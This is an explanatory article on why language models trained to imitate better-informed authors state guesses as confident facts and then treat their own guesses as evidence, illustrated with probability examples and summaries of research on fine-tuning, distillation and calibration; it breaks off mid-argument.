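# Hallucination and self-delusion in sequence models that imitate better-informed authors

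## What a text model learns from authors who knew more than it does

In research on language models, a hallucination is a false claim that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations plausible falsehoods and notes that they differ fundamentally from the perceptual experience the word normally refers to. According to one of several proposed explanations, they arise because the people who wrote the training text often knew things they did not write down. A model that learns to continue their writing learns to make the claims they would make, whether or not it has the information to support them. Self-delusion, which some researchers call auto-suggestive delusion, is a further fault with the same origin, in which the model treats its own unfounded claim as evidence when it continues writing. Both faults can arise in any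 sequence model, a system that learns to predict the next item in a series, of which language models are the most familiar kind.

### How a language model learns to write

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce writing, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. This is called sampling. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the drawn token as caused by the text so far, the model and random noise. The truth about the subject can therefore affect the draw only if it has already influenced the text or the model.

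Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeatedly adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge collection of text. Often several continuations are plausible, and the best the model can do is spread its probability across them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a pretrained model as a passive observer. Its training never exposes it to the consequences of its own output, so it has no pressure to distinguish its own writing from anyone else's.

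A pretrained model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same next-token training on example prompts with target answers, usually written by people. Roughly speaking, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, pretraining builds the model's knowledge of the world and its fluency, while SFT teaches it to answer in a question-and-answer format.

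SFT is a form of behavior cloning, which means training a model to maximize the probability of an expert's recorded actions or words. Pretraining on human text is arguably behavior cloning too, but on a far larger scale and without anyone checking whether the writers are experts.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a prompt without a target answer and writes its own. A person or an automatic scorer then grades the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Goldberg notes that this is harder to do well, partly because a single score for a whole answer does little to show which parts were good. But the model gets feedback on its own answers, which imitation never provides.

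### The biographer and the parish register

Suppose a biographer is writing about a little-known Austrian composer. She visits the parish where the family lived, finds the entry in the register, and writes "The composer was born in Graz" without citing a source. A reader sees the name of the town, stated without hedging, but can't tell from the sentence that she checked the register.

The biographer is a better-informed author, meaning one who relied on information that does not appear in the text before the claim. What she found in the register is hidden information, for which the mathematical literature uses the Greek letter θ (theta). In *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, θ can also stand for a writer's intention or emotional state.

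Whether hidden information causes trouble depends on the model. If the composer were Mozart, a great many other documents would mention Salzburg, and pretraining would have stored the fact. If the user had pasted the register entry into the prompt, the model could read it there. The difficult case is the one in which the birthplace is neither in the prompt nor in the model. (To say that a model "knows" a fact means only that it reliably gives the right answer when asked in various ways. Nothing about understanding follows.)

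Two ideas from statistics help explain what goes wrong in that case. One is conditioning, which means updating one's beliefs on an observation. Someone who reads "born in Graz" in a careful biography should now expect that the subject grew up in Graz and perhaps had a first teacher there. This is because the word "Graz" is evidence about what caused the biographer to write it, which here was an entry in a register.

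A confounder is a common cause of two things, so one predicts the other well even when neither affects the other. In the biography, the confounder is the composer's real birthplace, as the biographer knew it. It led her to write "Graz" and shaped the facts about schools and teachers in her next paragraph. So in her book, and in thousands like it, the town named in the first sentence predicts the later details very well. Writing the town's name did not cause those details, and the two are connected only through what she knew.

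The same word can deserve different treatment depending on where it came from. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) illustrates this with a statistician modeling a series of measurements. She observes a first value, updates her beliefs about the source, and then uses her model to simulate a second value. She would never update on the simulated value as a measurement, because it only reflects what was already in her model. The causal literature has a separate operation, intervening, for values people set themselves. She can learn about the effects of an intervention if the source reacts to the number she hands in, but she learns nothing from the intervention about what was true beforehand.

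### Confident guessing and self-delusion

A model that imitates an author copies the author's confidence without the author's knowledge. For example, a pretrained model continuing a biography of an obscure Austrian composer has to put some town after "born in". It might give Vienna 30 percent, Graz 10 percent, Linz 8 percent, and divide the rest among smaller places (the numbers are invented). This may be a sensible spread if one knows only that the composer was Austrian. The sampling program then draws one town, perhaps Vienna, and the text reads "The composer was born in Vienna." Biographers who don't know a birthplace tend to leave it out, and those who know it state it flatly, so an admission of ignorance is an unlikely continuation and the guess is worded like a fact someone looked up.

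The second claim, self-delusion, concerns the text that follows "Vienna", which is now part of the input. In the training text, authors who named a birthplace knew it, and the model learned to predict accordingly. It now gives more probability to a Viennese childhood and a Viennese teacher than it did one sentence earlier, although "Vienna" came from a random draw. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A model answering a question about a research paper is uncertain who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input names Maxwell as the author, and it may continue as if the invented name were correct.

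The Viennese childhood is a good forecast of how a biography that begins in Vienna would continue, and a novelist using the model would want this consistency. The mistake arises when someone reads the output as statements about the composer. Douglas and colleagues stress that self-delusion is not a failure to predict the training data, so training a larger model on more of the same data would not remove it. That seems right for the structure of the problem, though a larger model may have stored more birthplaces and so guess less often.

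Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the other. A model might state a wrong birthplace flatly and stop there, or withdraw it as soon as the user asks for a source. A model might also begin with a properly hedged guess ("probably Vienna") and three paragraphs later write as though the matter were settled. Self-delusion should matter less when the rest of the input is informative. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when the observations already reveal most of θ, and a large difference when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

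G. and Lindsey tested something close to whether present-day models treat their own words like anyone else's. They gave the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answers that the fine-tuned version and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. They then measured the entropy of each version's next-token predictions, which is how widely the probability was spread. The pretrained version had nearly the same entropy on the fine-tuned version's answers as on the other models' answers, but the fine-tuned version had clearly lower entropy on its own. Further training therefore produces some recognition of a model's own output, at least implicitly. But the recognition takes the form of narrower predictions, and a model that discounted its own claims as evidence would not obviously behave that way. The experiment also did not measure whether the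 claims in the text were true.

### Which errors, and which confidence

Published work uses "hallucination" for errors with quite different causes. If a model never learned a composer's birthplace and supplies one anyway, the error is a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, none gave the right title or year, and two named the wrong university.

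A model may correctly place Mozart's birth in Salzburg, then answer "Linz" after a company fine-tunes it on new facts about other people. This is factual forgetting, meaning that the model gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning to a question it previously answered correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "hallucination" only for this kind of error, and explicitly separates it from errors caused by gaps in pretraining knowledge. The model had the fact and fine-tuning damaged its access to it, so explaining the error doesn't require a biographer who knew more than the model. The paper's hallucination rates therefore measure something different from how often a model invents birthdays, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

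Some errors fit neither description. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and the prompt contained everything needed to find it. One could reasonably extend the idea of hidden information to results that an author worked out mentally and the model cannot work out, such as a count or a sum, but the parish register is a clearer example.

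"Confidence" is also ambiguous. It can mean the probability the model gave to a token or the confidence the finished sentence expresses. In the composer example, the model gave Vienna a probability of 30 percent, but the sentence contained no hedge. Calibration is agreement between the confidence given to claims and the share of them that are true. The model's token probabilities could be extremely well calibrated, with 30 percent of such guesses turning out right, while its sentences, which are normally all a user sees, would still be badly overconfident.

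Repeating a question can reveal uncertainty that a single answer does not show. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, each as a bare date with no hint of uncertainty. The correct date is in the autumn. Three answers are too few to estimate a distribution, but their disagreement suggests that the probability was spread over many dates. Following the instruction in that situation would have meant abstaining, either by saying "I don't know" or by refusing to answer.

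### Where the ideas came from

The causal half of the argument is older than today's language models. Around 2010 Ortega and Braun were working on adaptive control, the problem of controlling a machine or environment whose behavior is not known in advance. They wanted to combine a set of experts, each designed for one possible environment, and found that the combined system went wrong if it updated on its own actions as it did on observations. In October 2021 Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind applied the argument to large sequence models, including language models. By the end of that year AI alignment researchers were also discussing the imitation half, which they called behavior cloning. They argued that a model that copies a better-informed person will guess what that person knew and then act as if it had known it too. The argument reached a much wider audience through *Reinforcement Learning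 from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023), a lecture John Schulman gave at Berkeley that April. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and, according to Manke, who interviewed him during the visit, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he argued that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it does not already have teaches it to make answers up, and he looked to reinforcement learning to teach it when to express uncertainty. Goldberg explained the argument at greater length the same month, and admitted that he had until then been puzzled about why reinforcement learning was needed.

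## Why imitation turns a guess into a confident claim

The claim that an imitator copies its authors' confidence without their knowledge follows from an elementary rule of probability. Let h stand for one value that the hidden information θ might take, such as "Graz" in the parish register, and let x stand for a sentence the author might write next. An author who has seen h writes x with probability P(x|h). The model cannot see h. At best it can learn from its training text how often each value of h lies behind a passage like the one in front of it, which is P(h). Its best prediction of the next sentence is then an average over everything the author might have known:

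P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h), where the sum runs over all values of h.

(Both probabilities also depend on the text so far, which the formula leaves out for brevity.)

The right-hand side can also be read as a two-step procedure that draws a value of h at random from P(h), then writes what an author who had observed that value would write. This produces every sentence exactly as often as drawing x directly from P(x), so the two can't be distinguished by counting finished sentences. A perfect imitator of biographers therefore writes like someone who picks a town's name at random and then treats it as the entry in the register. The model need not go through these steps internally, since the equivalence concerns only its output. In 2021, alignment researchers made this equivalence the core of their case against behavior cloning.

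Training really does push a model toward this average. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove it for a student model that sees only a mathematics problem and learns to match a teacher that also sees a worked solution. Write q_h for the teacher's predictions when it sees solution h, p for the student's predictions, and p* for the average of q_h over the possible solutions. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how much worse one set of predictions does when the other set is the true one. On average over h, it splits into two parts:

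average of KL(q_h ‖ p) = average of KL(q_h ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

Training can change only the last term, which falls to zero when the student's predictions equal the average p*. The other term is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution, or roughly how much the teacher's words depend on the solution, which the student cannot see. The same reasoning applies when human authors replace the teacher, because ordinary next-token training minimizes the same loss up to a constant.

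### Three possible birthplaces

Suppose that, given the text so far, the composer's birthplace is Vienna with probability 0.5, Graz with 0.3 and Linz with 0.2. Suppose also that every biographer checks the register and states the town without hedging. A biographer who found "Graz" writes "The composer was born in Graz" with probability 1, and likewise for the other towns. The formula then gives the three sentences probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives any sentence containing "probably" or "perhaps" a probability of zero.

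The sampling program's sentence contains no hedge, whichever town it draws. The sentence is true if the drawn town matches the real one, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 for Vienna, 0.3 × 0.3 for Graz and 0.2 × 0.2 for Linz, or 38 percent in total. The program is therefore wrong 62 percent of the time, using the same wording as biographers who were always right. Always picking the most probable town would raise the share of true answers to 50 percent, but the sentences would still contain no hedge.

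The training objective discourages the model from learning to hedge. If the model moved half of its probability from flat sentences to hedged ones, each flat sentence in the training text would become half as likely, which would add exactly one bit of loss per example. Nothing would offset this increase, since these authors never hedge.

Real authors sometimes admit that they don't know. Suppose one biographer in ten finds the register page missing and writes "The composer's birthplace is unknown." The formula now gives that sentence a probability of 10 percent, because 10 percent of the authors were ignorant. The model writes it at that rate whether or not pretraining has stored the birthplace. If the birthplace is stored, the model names the right town in the other 90 percent of cases. If it isn't, the model names the right town in about 34 percent of all cases and a wrong one in about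 56 percent.

In practice, imitation can still teach a model some appropriate hedging. Biographers of obscure composers probably lack information more often than biographers of Mozart, so a model that has learned that a composer is obscure will hedge more about him. This helps when the model and the biographers lack the same facts, but not with the many facts that are easy to look up in an archive and rare in the training text.

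### Unasked questions and mental arithmetic

The same argument applies to questions the model fails to ask. People rarely ask about common sense, since they already have it. Someone told to "put the shopping away" does not ask whether the ice cream should go in the freezer. A model with patchier common sense ought to ask more often, but if it imitates people it will ask as rarely as they do. Where it lacks the answer, it will in effect guess and carry on as if it had known.

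Nobody can put everything the author knew into the prompt to prevent this, because people take a great deal for granted in even a short exchange. If the person preparing the prompt forgets something, the model fills the gap with a guess. No error message appears, and the output looks the same as it would have with the missing fact supplied.

A model may also have all the author's information but be worse at computing with it. Suppose a task awards one point for each correct multiplication and deducts a tenth of a point for using a calculator, which is always right. A person who gets 95 percent of the problems right in her head does better without the calculator, averaging 0.95 points instead of 0.9. A model that gets 40 percent right should use the calculator every time. If it has learned from recordings of her work, it will avoid the calculator as she did and score half a point less per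 problem, on average, than it would with the calculator.

Here the model has the same digits the person had. Strictly speaking, the formula does not apply, because the digits determine the product, and an imitator with unlimited computing power would not have to guess. A real model has limited computing power, so in practice the product is as hidden from it as the parish register. This half of the argument seems to me the more worrying one for long chains of reasoning, where authors often skip steps they found easy.

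### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not have

Schulman applied the argument to supervised fine-tuning, where the better-informed author is the worker who writes the target answers. According to The Decoder's report on his 2023 talk, he compared a pretrained model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a function that turns the graph's contents into answers. If the fine-tuning data gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars, the fact is already in the graph, and the model learns only to output it.

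Schulman's other example was a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If "Solo" is not in the graph, no function that only reads the graph can produce it. Training still rewards the model for giving that answer, so the model can learn to supply a plausible title when it doesn't have the real one. This can happen even though the target answer is correct, because the answer is missing from the graph, and the workers who write fine-tuning data usually don't know what the graph contains.

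Goldberg distinguished three kinds of query to show where this matters. In a text-grounded query, such as a request to summarize a document, the prompt supplies what the answer needs, so little remains hidden. A creative query, such as a request for a story, has no true answer. The problem arises with knowledge-seeking queries like "What are common causes of flu?", where the user expects a true answer drawn from what the model has stored.

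Goldberg argues that for these questions, supervised training "teaches the model to lie". If the model has the answer, training strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact, and this should carry over to similar questions. If the model lacks the answer, it may memorize that one question-answer pair, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalize, and learn to produce an answer when it doesn't have one. Trainers want the model to generalize, but in this case generalizing leads it to make up answers.

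"Lie" is too strong a word for a model that has no contrary belief to hide. Goldberg also writes that the argument "provably holds", but the argument shows only that the training target doesn't distinguish between recalling and guessing. How much a model learns to guess depends on how it splits its learning between memorizing and generalizing, and only experiments can settle that.

Adding "I don't know" to the target answers does not solve the problem by itself, because the trainers would have to know which questions the model cannot answer. Goldberg points out that they can easily teach the model a rule such as never answering questions about people. But a topic-based rule is a poor substitute for abstaining when the model does not know the answer.

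### Authors who know less than the model

The formula also applies when the model knows more than the author. A biographer who never found the birth register writes that the birthplace is unknown, and a model that imitates the biographer faithfully may write the same even though the town is stored in its weights. A model that is better at arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator it doesn't need. It may also gather information because the person did and then not use it, since using it would lead to a better decision than the person made.

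Needless caution is usually less dangerous than confident guessing, but it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate a model that is only reproducing other people's limits. The same model can be overconfident about local history and too cautious about chemistry, depending on who wrote the training text on each subject.

### Copying a stronger model

Many developers of open models have fine-tuned them on answers from ChatGPT or similar systems, because such answers cost far less than human ones. The better-informed author is then another model. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted in 2023 that a small model trained this way would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg warned the same year that it might also decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model could not answer them.

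In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly public conversations with ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified 57 percent of the open model LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98 or 99 percent afterward, the same as for ChatGPT.

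Accuracy, however, fell on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitator listed the differences between two learning algorithms neatly, with an overview and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but every point in its list was wrong.

This is what one would expect if imitation transfers tone but not knowledge. It is weaker evidence that imitation caused more guessing. Gudibande and colleagues themselves attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and short test questions. They also found that training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the test raised the scores to 22 and 27. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schulman's prediction, even though many of those answers were presumably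 new to the smaller model, because the test counts only correct answers. A model that guesses more readily can give more correct answers and also more false ones, so the higher scores don't show whether hallucination rose or fell.

ChatGPT and LLaMA differ in size, training data and much else. More recent work on self-distillation comes closer to isolating the effect of hidden information, because the same model serves as both teacher and student. Both get the problem, but only the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution.

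Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes a model's style. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used 182.5 of these words per answer without help and 8.8 with the full solution in view. Most of the drop came from answers shrinking from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from about 14 to about 5.

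They next fine-tuned the model on 800 answers it had written with the solution in view, and separately on 800 it had written unaided. The original model scored 54.79 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 51.04 after training on the unaided answers and 20.21 after training on the solution-guided ones. All the training answers were correct, so correctness cannot explain the difference. Length might explain part of it, because the guided answers were about a sixth as long, and training a model to be brief may by itself make it stop checking its work. The experiment also covers only mathematics, where a missing doubt leads to a failed derivation rather than an invented fact such as a birthplace.

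A smaller observation from Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) illustrates the formula more directly. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, they trained students to match teachers that saw a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems. At test time the students saw only the question, yet some wrote phrases like "the given solution", as if they had observed h. The paper does not report how often this happened.

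They found that the extra information raised the share of 725 problems that the teacher solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4 percent with the question alone to between 95.9 and 99.4 percent. But the students of these better-informed teachers scored 56, 56 and 63 percent on the 2025 AIME, while the model scored 66 percent before training. Most of the teachers' predictions were harmless. Teacher and student disagreed strongly on only about 3 percent of tokens, but those tokens accounted for just over half of the total disagreement. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this literature, likewise concludes that the extra information distorts a teacher's predictions at only a small fraction of tokens.

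Hossain and colleagues tested where the hidden solution makes a difference by cutting off a student's attempts partway through and letting the model continue with or without the solution. From attempts that had been heading for a wrong answer, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered 77 percent of the time with the solution and 37 percent without it. From attempts that had been going well, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap on failing attempts was smaller, with 67 percent recovering with the solution and 50 percent without it. A stronger model can work out more of what the teacher saw, so size helps with this kind of hidden information. Size helps with an obscure birthplace only if the larger model has stored it, because no model can derive it.

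### What exactly is miscalibrated

The model's token probabilities in the three-town example are perfectly calibrated, since half of all such composers did come from Vienna. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes strong empirical and theoretical evidence that models with only pretraining are typically calibrated in their next-token predictions.

But those probabilities are forecasts of what an author will write. They are also probabilities about the composer only because the authors in the example always wrote the truth. The miscalibration is in the wording, because a reader used to biographers will take an unqualified "born in Vienna" as nearly certain, though it is true only half the time. The unqualified sentences about Graz and Linz are true even less often.

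The same goes for the sentence "The composer's birthplace is unknown." The model gives it a probability of 10 percent and 10 percent of authors write it, so the forecast is as good as it can be. But the reader can't tell from the sentence whether the model has the fact. Asking the model for a percentage doesn't necessarily help either. If writers habitually say they are 90 percent sure when they are right 70 percent of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will do the same.

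Imitating better-informed authors can make a model's wording more confident while making its probabilities more spread out. Hossain and colleagues prove that the best student's predictions have at least as much entropy as the teacher's have on average. In the three-town example, each biographer's choice of town has zero entropy, while the model's has about 1.5 bits. Kim and colleagues found that the wording, however, became more confident. Both effects follow from averaging over authors who were each sure of something different.

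Actual training falls short of this ideal. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's outputs, makes each student's predictions too narrow, while students trained separately still differ from one another. One plausible reason is that a student often sees only one answer to each question and learns it as the only possible answer. If three students were each nearly certain of a different birthplace for the same person, you could detect the uncertainty only by comparing their answers.

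Fine-tuning for chat also distorts a model's probabilities without making them useless. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* examined 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found their probabilities consistently miscalibrated. But in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. Such a model could use these probabilities to decide when to say "probably", but imitation doesn't train it to express its uncertainty unless the authors it imitates expressed theirs.

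### Whether fine-tuning simply stores the fact

The other main objection is to Schulman's picture of a fixed knowledge graph. In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader took the talk to be about light fine-tuning that adjusts only the last layers of a network. The reader argued that training that updates all the weights can also change the graph, and is then much like pretraining. Another reader added that training on the Solo question makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" next time, which is the desired result.

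That is true of the Solo question, and Goldberg's argument allows for it as harmless memorization. The dispute is about how the example affects the model's answers to other questions. A single training step could partly store one film title and also make the model somewhat more likely to produce titles in general. Pretraining doesn't prevent guessing either, because a pretrained model that has not stored a birthplace still has to spread its probability over towns, and it will still state one flatly if the authors it imitates did. Updating every weight therefore weakens the claim that the model cannot learn the new answer, but leaves open what else it learns from the example. Experiments that fine-tune models on new facts can measure this directly.

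A third commenter cited published results that seemed to show the opposite. In OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that Schulman helped to develop, the supervised models hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those trained with reinforcement learning. Someone pointed out in reply that the chart pooled models of different sizes, and that the supervised models did better than the reinforcement learning models only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. The difficulty largely remains, because the largest model is the one people most wanted to use.

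The InstructGPT result counts against any blanket statement that supervised fine-tuning increases hallucination. A pretrained model often does not address the question at all, and learning to stick to a document in the prompt may prevent more false statements than learning to guess adds. Goldberg's claim covers only knowledge-seeking queries whose answers the model lacks. Testing it would require identifying those queries before fine-tuning and counting the false answers to them separately.

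## How a model mistakes its own output for evidence

When a model guesses a birthplace, the guess becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterward. Ortega and colleagues worked out what a model should infer from its own earlier choices, and what it infers instead if it treats them as someone else's. They open with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food ordering system. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the system answers cheeseburgers. The customer objects that the menu is tacos, and the system agrees. When the customer asks again, the system goes back to cheeseburgers.

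### The prize and the frog

The smallest worked example has two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told. Here θ is the number of the box with the prize, a is the box someone opens, and o is its contents.

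The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) / P(a=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1,

and the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now suppose the model has to open a box itself. It has no information about θ, so it draws a box at random from the same probabilities, say box 1. Its input is now the same as when the expert opened box 1, so it makes the same calculation and again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain of a prize if it had drawn box 2, but it actually finds a frog half the time.

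The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a). The expert's choice was evidence about θ because the expert knew θ. The model's random draw had nothing to do with θ, so each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2:

P(prize | do(a=1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a=1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Conditioning uses the same sum with P(θ | a) in place of P(θ), which gives 1.

If the chosen box then contains a frog, the conditioning model cannot update its beliefs. It gave that outcome a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. If the model had treated its choice as an intervention, the frog would show that the prize is in the other box.

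Douglas and colleagues illustrate the same structure with a stock trader who has private information and always buys before a rise and sells before a fall. A model trained only on the trades buys or sells at random and forecasts a profit either way.

### One factor too many

Once the box is open, the model can update its probabilities for θ on the contents as well. The two ways of doing this are

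conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. That factor belongs in the formula when an expert made the choice. When the model made it, the factor credits the choice with knowledge that nobody used. Both versions keep P(o | θ, a), so the model can still learn from the effects of what it did.

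When a model treats its own answer as evidence, the update does not favor any particular answer on average. Averaged over the answers a that the model might draw, its updated probabilities for the unknown fact θ equal the original ones, since Σ P(a) P(θ | a) = P(θ). In a single attempt, however, conditioning replaces the model's uncertainty with certainty about an answer drawn at random. If biographers always name the right town and a model gives Vienna a 30 percent probability, it will end up certain of Vienna in 30 percent of its attempts.

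Ortega and Braun considered the objection that nearly all methods of adaptive control condition on past actions and work well without any causal theory. In those methods, a decision rule determines the action without access to θ, so P(a | θ) is the same for every θ and cancels out of the formula. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does with its own tokens and a user's.

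Whether to drop the factor also depends on the direction of causation. If a stagehand put the prize in whichever box the model named, the choice would determine θ, and the model would be right to expect a prize. Similarly, when a novelist writes that a character was born in Vienna, the sentence makes it true, so a model continuing the novel can properly infer a Viennese childhood from its own words. In a biography, the same sentence reports a fact that was settled long before. Probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Ortega and Braun point out that two causal models can imply the same observed frequencies but different effects of interventions.

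The brain may solve a similar problem. Ortega and colleagues mention that the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, which helps the brain distinguish sensations it caused from external ones. According to one hypothesis, this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### The five-armed bandit

The prize-or-frog problem ends after one move, but in a longer task a wrong inference also affects the next choice. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit, a slot machine with several arms, in this case five. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

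Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm as if some other given arm were (0.6 against 0.1), but the pull would be only a third as likely to win nothing (0.25 against 0.75). Conditioning on both the pull and the missing reward multiplies the odds in favor of arm 3 by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so a failed pull makes the arm look better. Treating the pull as an intervention leaves only the missing reward as evidence, which multiplies the odds by 1/3.

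| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Odds multiplier after a rewarded pull | 18 | 3 |
| Odds multiplier after an unrewarded pull | 2 | 1/3 |
| Probability that arm 3 is best after one failure (20% at the start) | 33% | 8% |
| Probability that arm 3 is best after five failures in a row | 89% | 0.1% |

A conditioning model that is almost certain of a wrong arm tends to stay stuck on it. Because it imitates the expert, it still pulls the best arm in a tenth of its rounds, and those pulls usually yield a reward, but this is not enough to correct its belief. On a geometric average, the odds of the best arm against the wrong one shrink by about 40 percent per round, whereas for an intervening model in the same position they grow by about 47 percent.

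Ortega and colleagues show three runs for each method, with the best arm labeled 1. One conditioning run pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times. Another settled on arm 2, which it pulled fourteen times in all. It won none of its last five rounds but still pulled arm 2 in four of them. The third alternated between arms 2 and 1 and happened to settle on arm 1.

The intervening runs tried more arms, and one did not pull arm 1 until the eleventh round. But over the last five rounds of all three runs, 14 of the 15 pulls were of arm 1. Some of that was luck, since even the expert pulls the best arm only 60 percent of the time. Three runs per method would be weak evidence on their own, but their results match the arithmetic.

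A larger simulation had already shown the same pattern. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes an agent that combines two experts, each designed for a different environment. Each expert assigned 90% probability to one of two actions and 60% to the matching observation. Over 1,000 runs, the intervening agent always settled on the right expert, while the conditioning agent sometimes settled on the wrong one. This happened because each action the conditioning agent takes while following an expert adds an average of 2.54 bits of apparent evidence for that expert, while a real observation adds only 0.12 bits. The agent's own choices therefore outweigh its observations by about twenty to one.

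### The rule for longer sequences

For a task with many rounds, Ortega and colleagues choose the next action from

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = Σ P(a_{t+1} | θ, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) P(θ | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}),

where the subscript 1:t means everything from round 1 to round t and the sum runs over θ. If θ stays the same throughout, the last factor is proportional to P(θ) multiplied by the probability of each observation given θ and what came before it. The probabilities of the model's own actions do not appear in it.

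Because the rule is an average over θ, one can also apply it by drawing a value of θ from the current probabilities and doing what an expert who knew that value would do. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandit problems. People usually justify it as a rule of thumb, but here it follows from the causal argument. It draws a new θ before every action, which matters a great deal for text.

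The rule performs well on the problems it was designed for. In simulations with ten-armed bandits, Ortega and Braun found that it earned less than Gittins indices at the start but did about as well over the long run. The Gittins indices took several hours to compute in advance. Ortega and Braun also proved that the rule converges on the right expert's behavior under two conditions. Roughly, the evidence must not vary too much from one run to the next, and hypotheses that remain indistinguishable while the right expert acts must call for the same actions.

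Conditioning on a goal can bring the delusion back. Suppose someone asks a model to continue the record of a card game that ends in a win. Wins are more common when the opponents hold weak cards, so the model assigns more probability to weak hands and plays too boldly. Ortega and colleagues explain that setting the goal is an action and gives no evidence about the cards.

Douglas and colleagues identify a related mistake, in which the hidden cause is the skill of whoever will make the later moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time. Among random players who win, two thirds opened with a heart, because only a quarter of those who open with a diamond go on to choose two more. A model trained on these players and asked for a win will therefore open with a heart two times out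 of three, even though it would always choose two more diamonds if it opened with one.

### When some of the words are the user's

In a conversation with a language model, the observations are the user's words and the actions are the model's. Ortega and colleagues consider four words, of which the user writes the first and third and the model writes the second. Before predicting the fourth, the model should update its probabilities for θ, whatever the authors of its training text knew, as follows:

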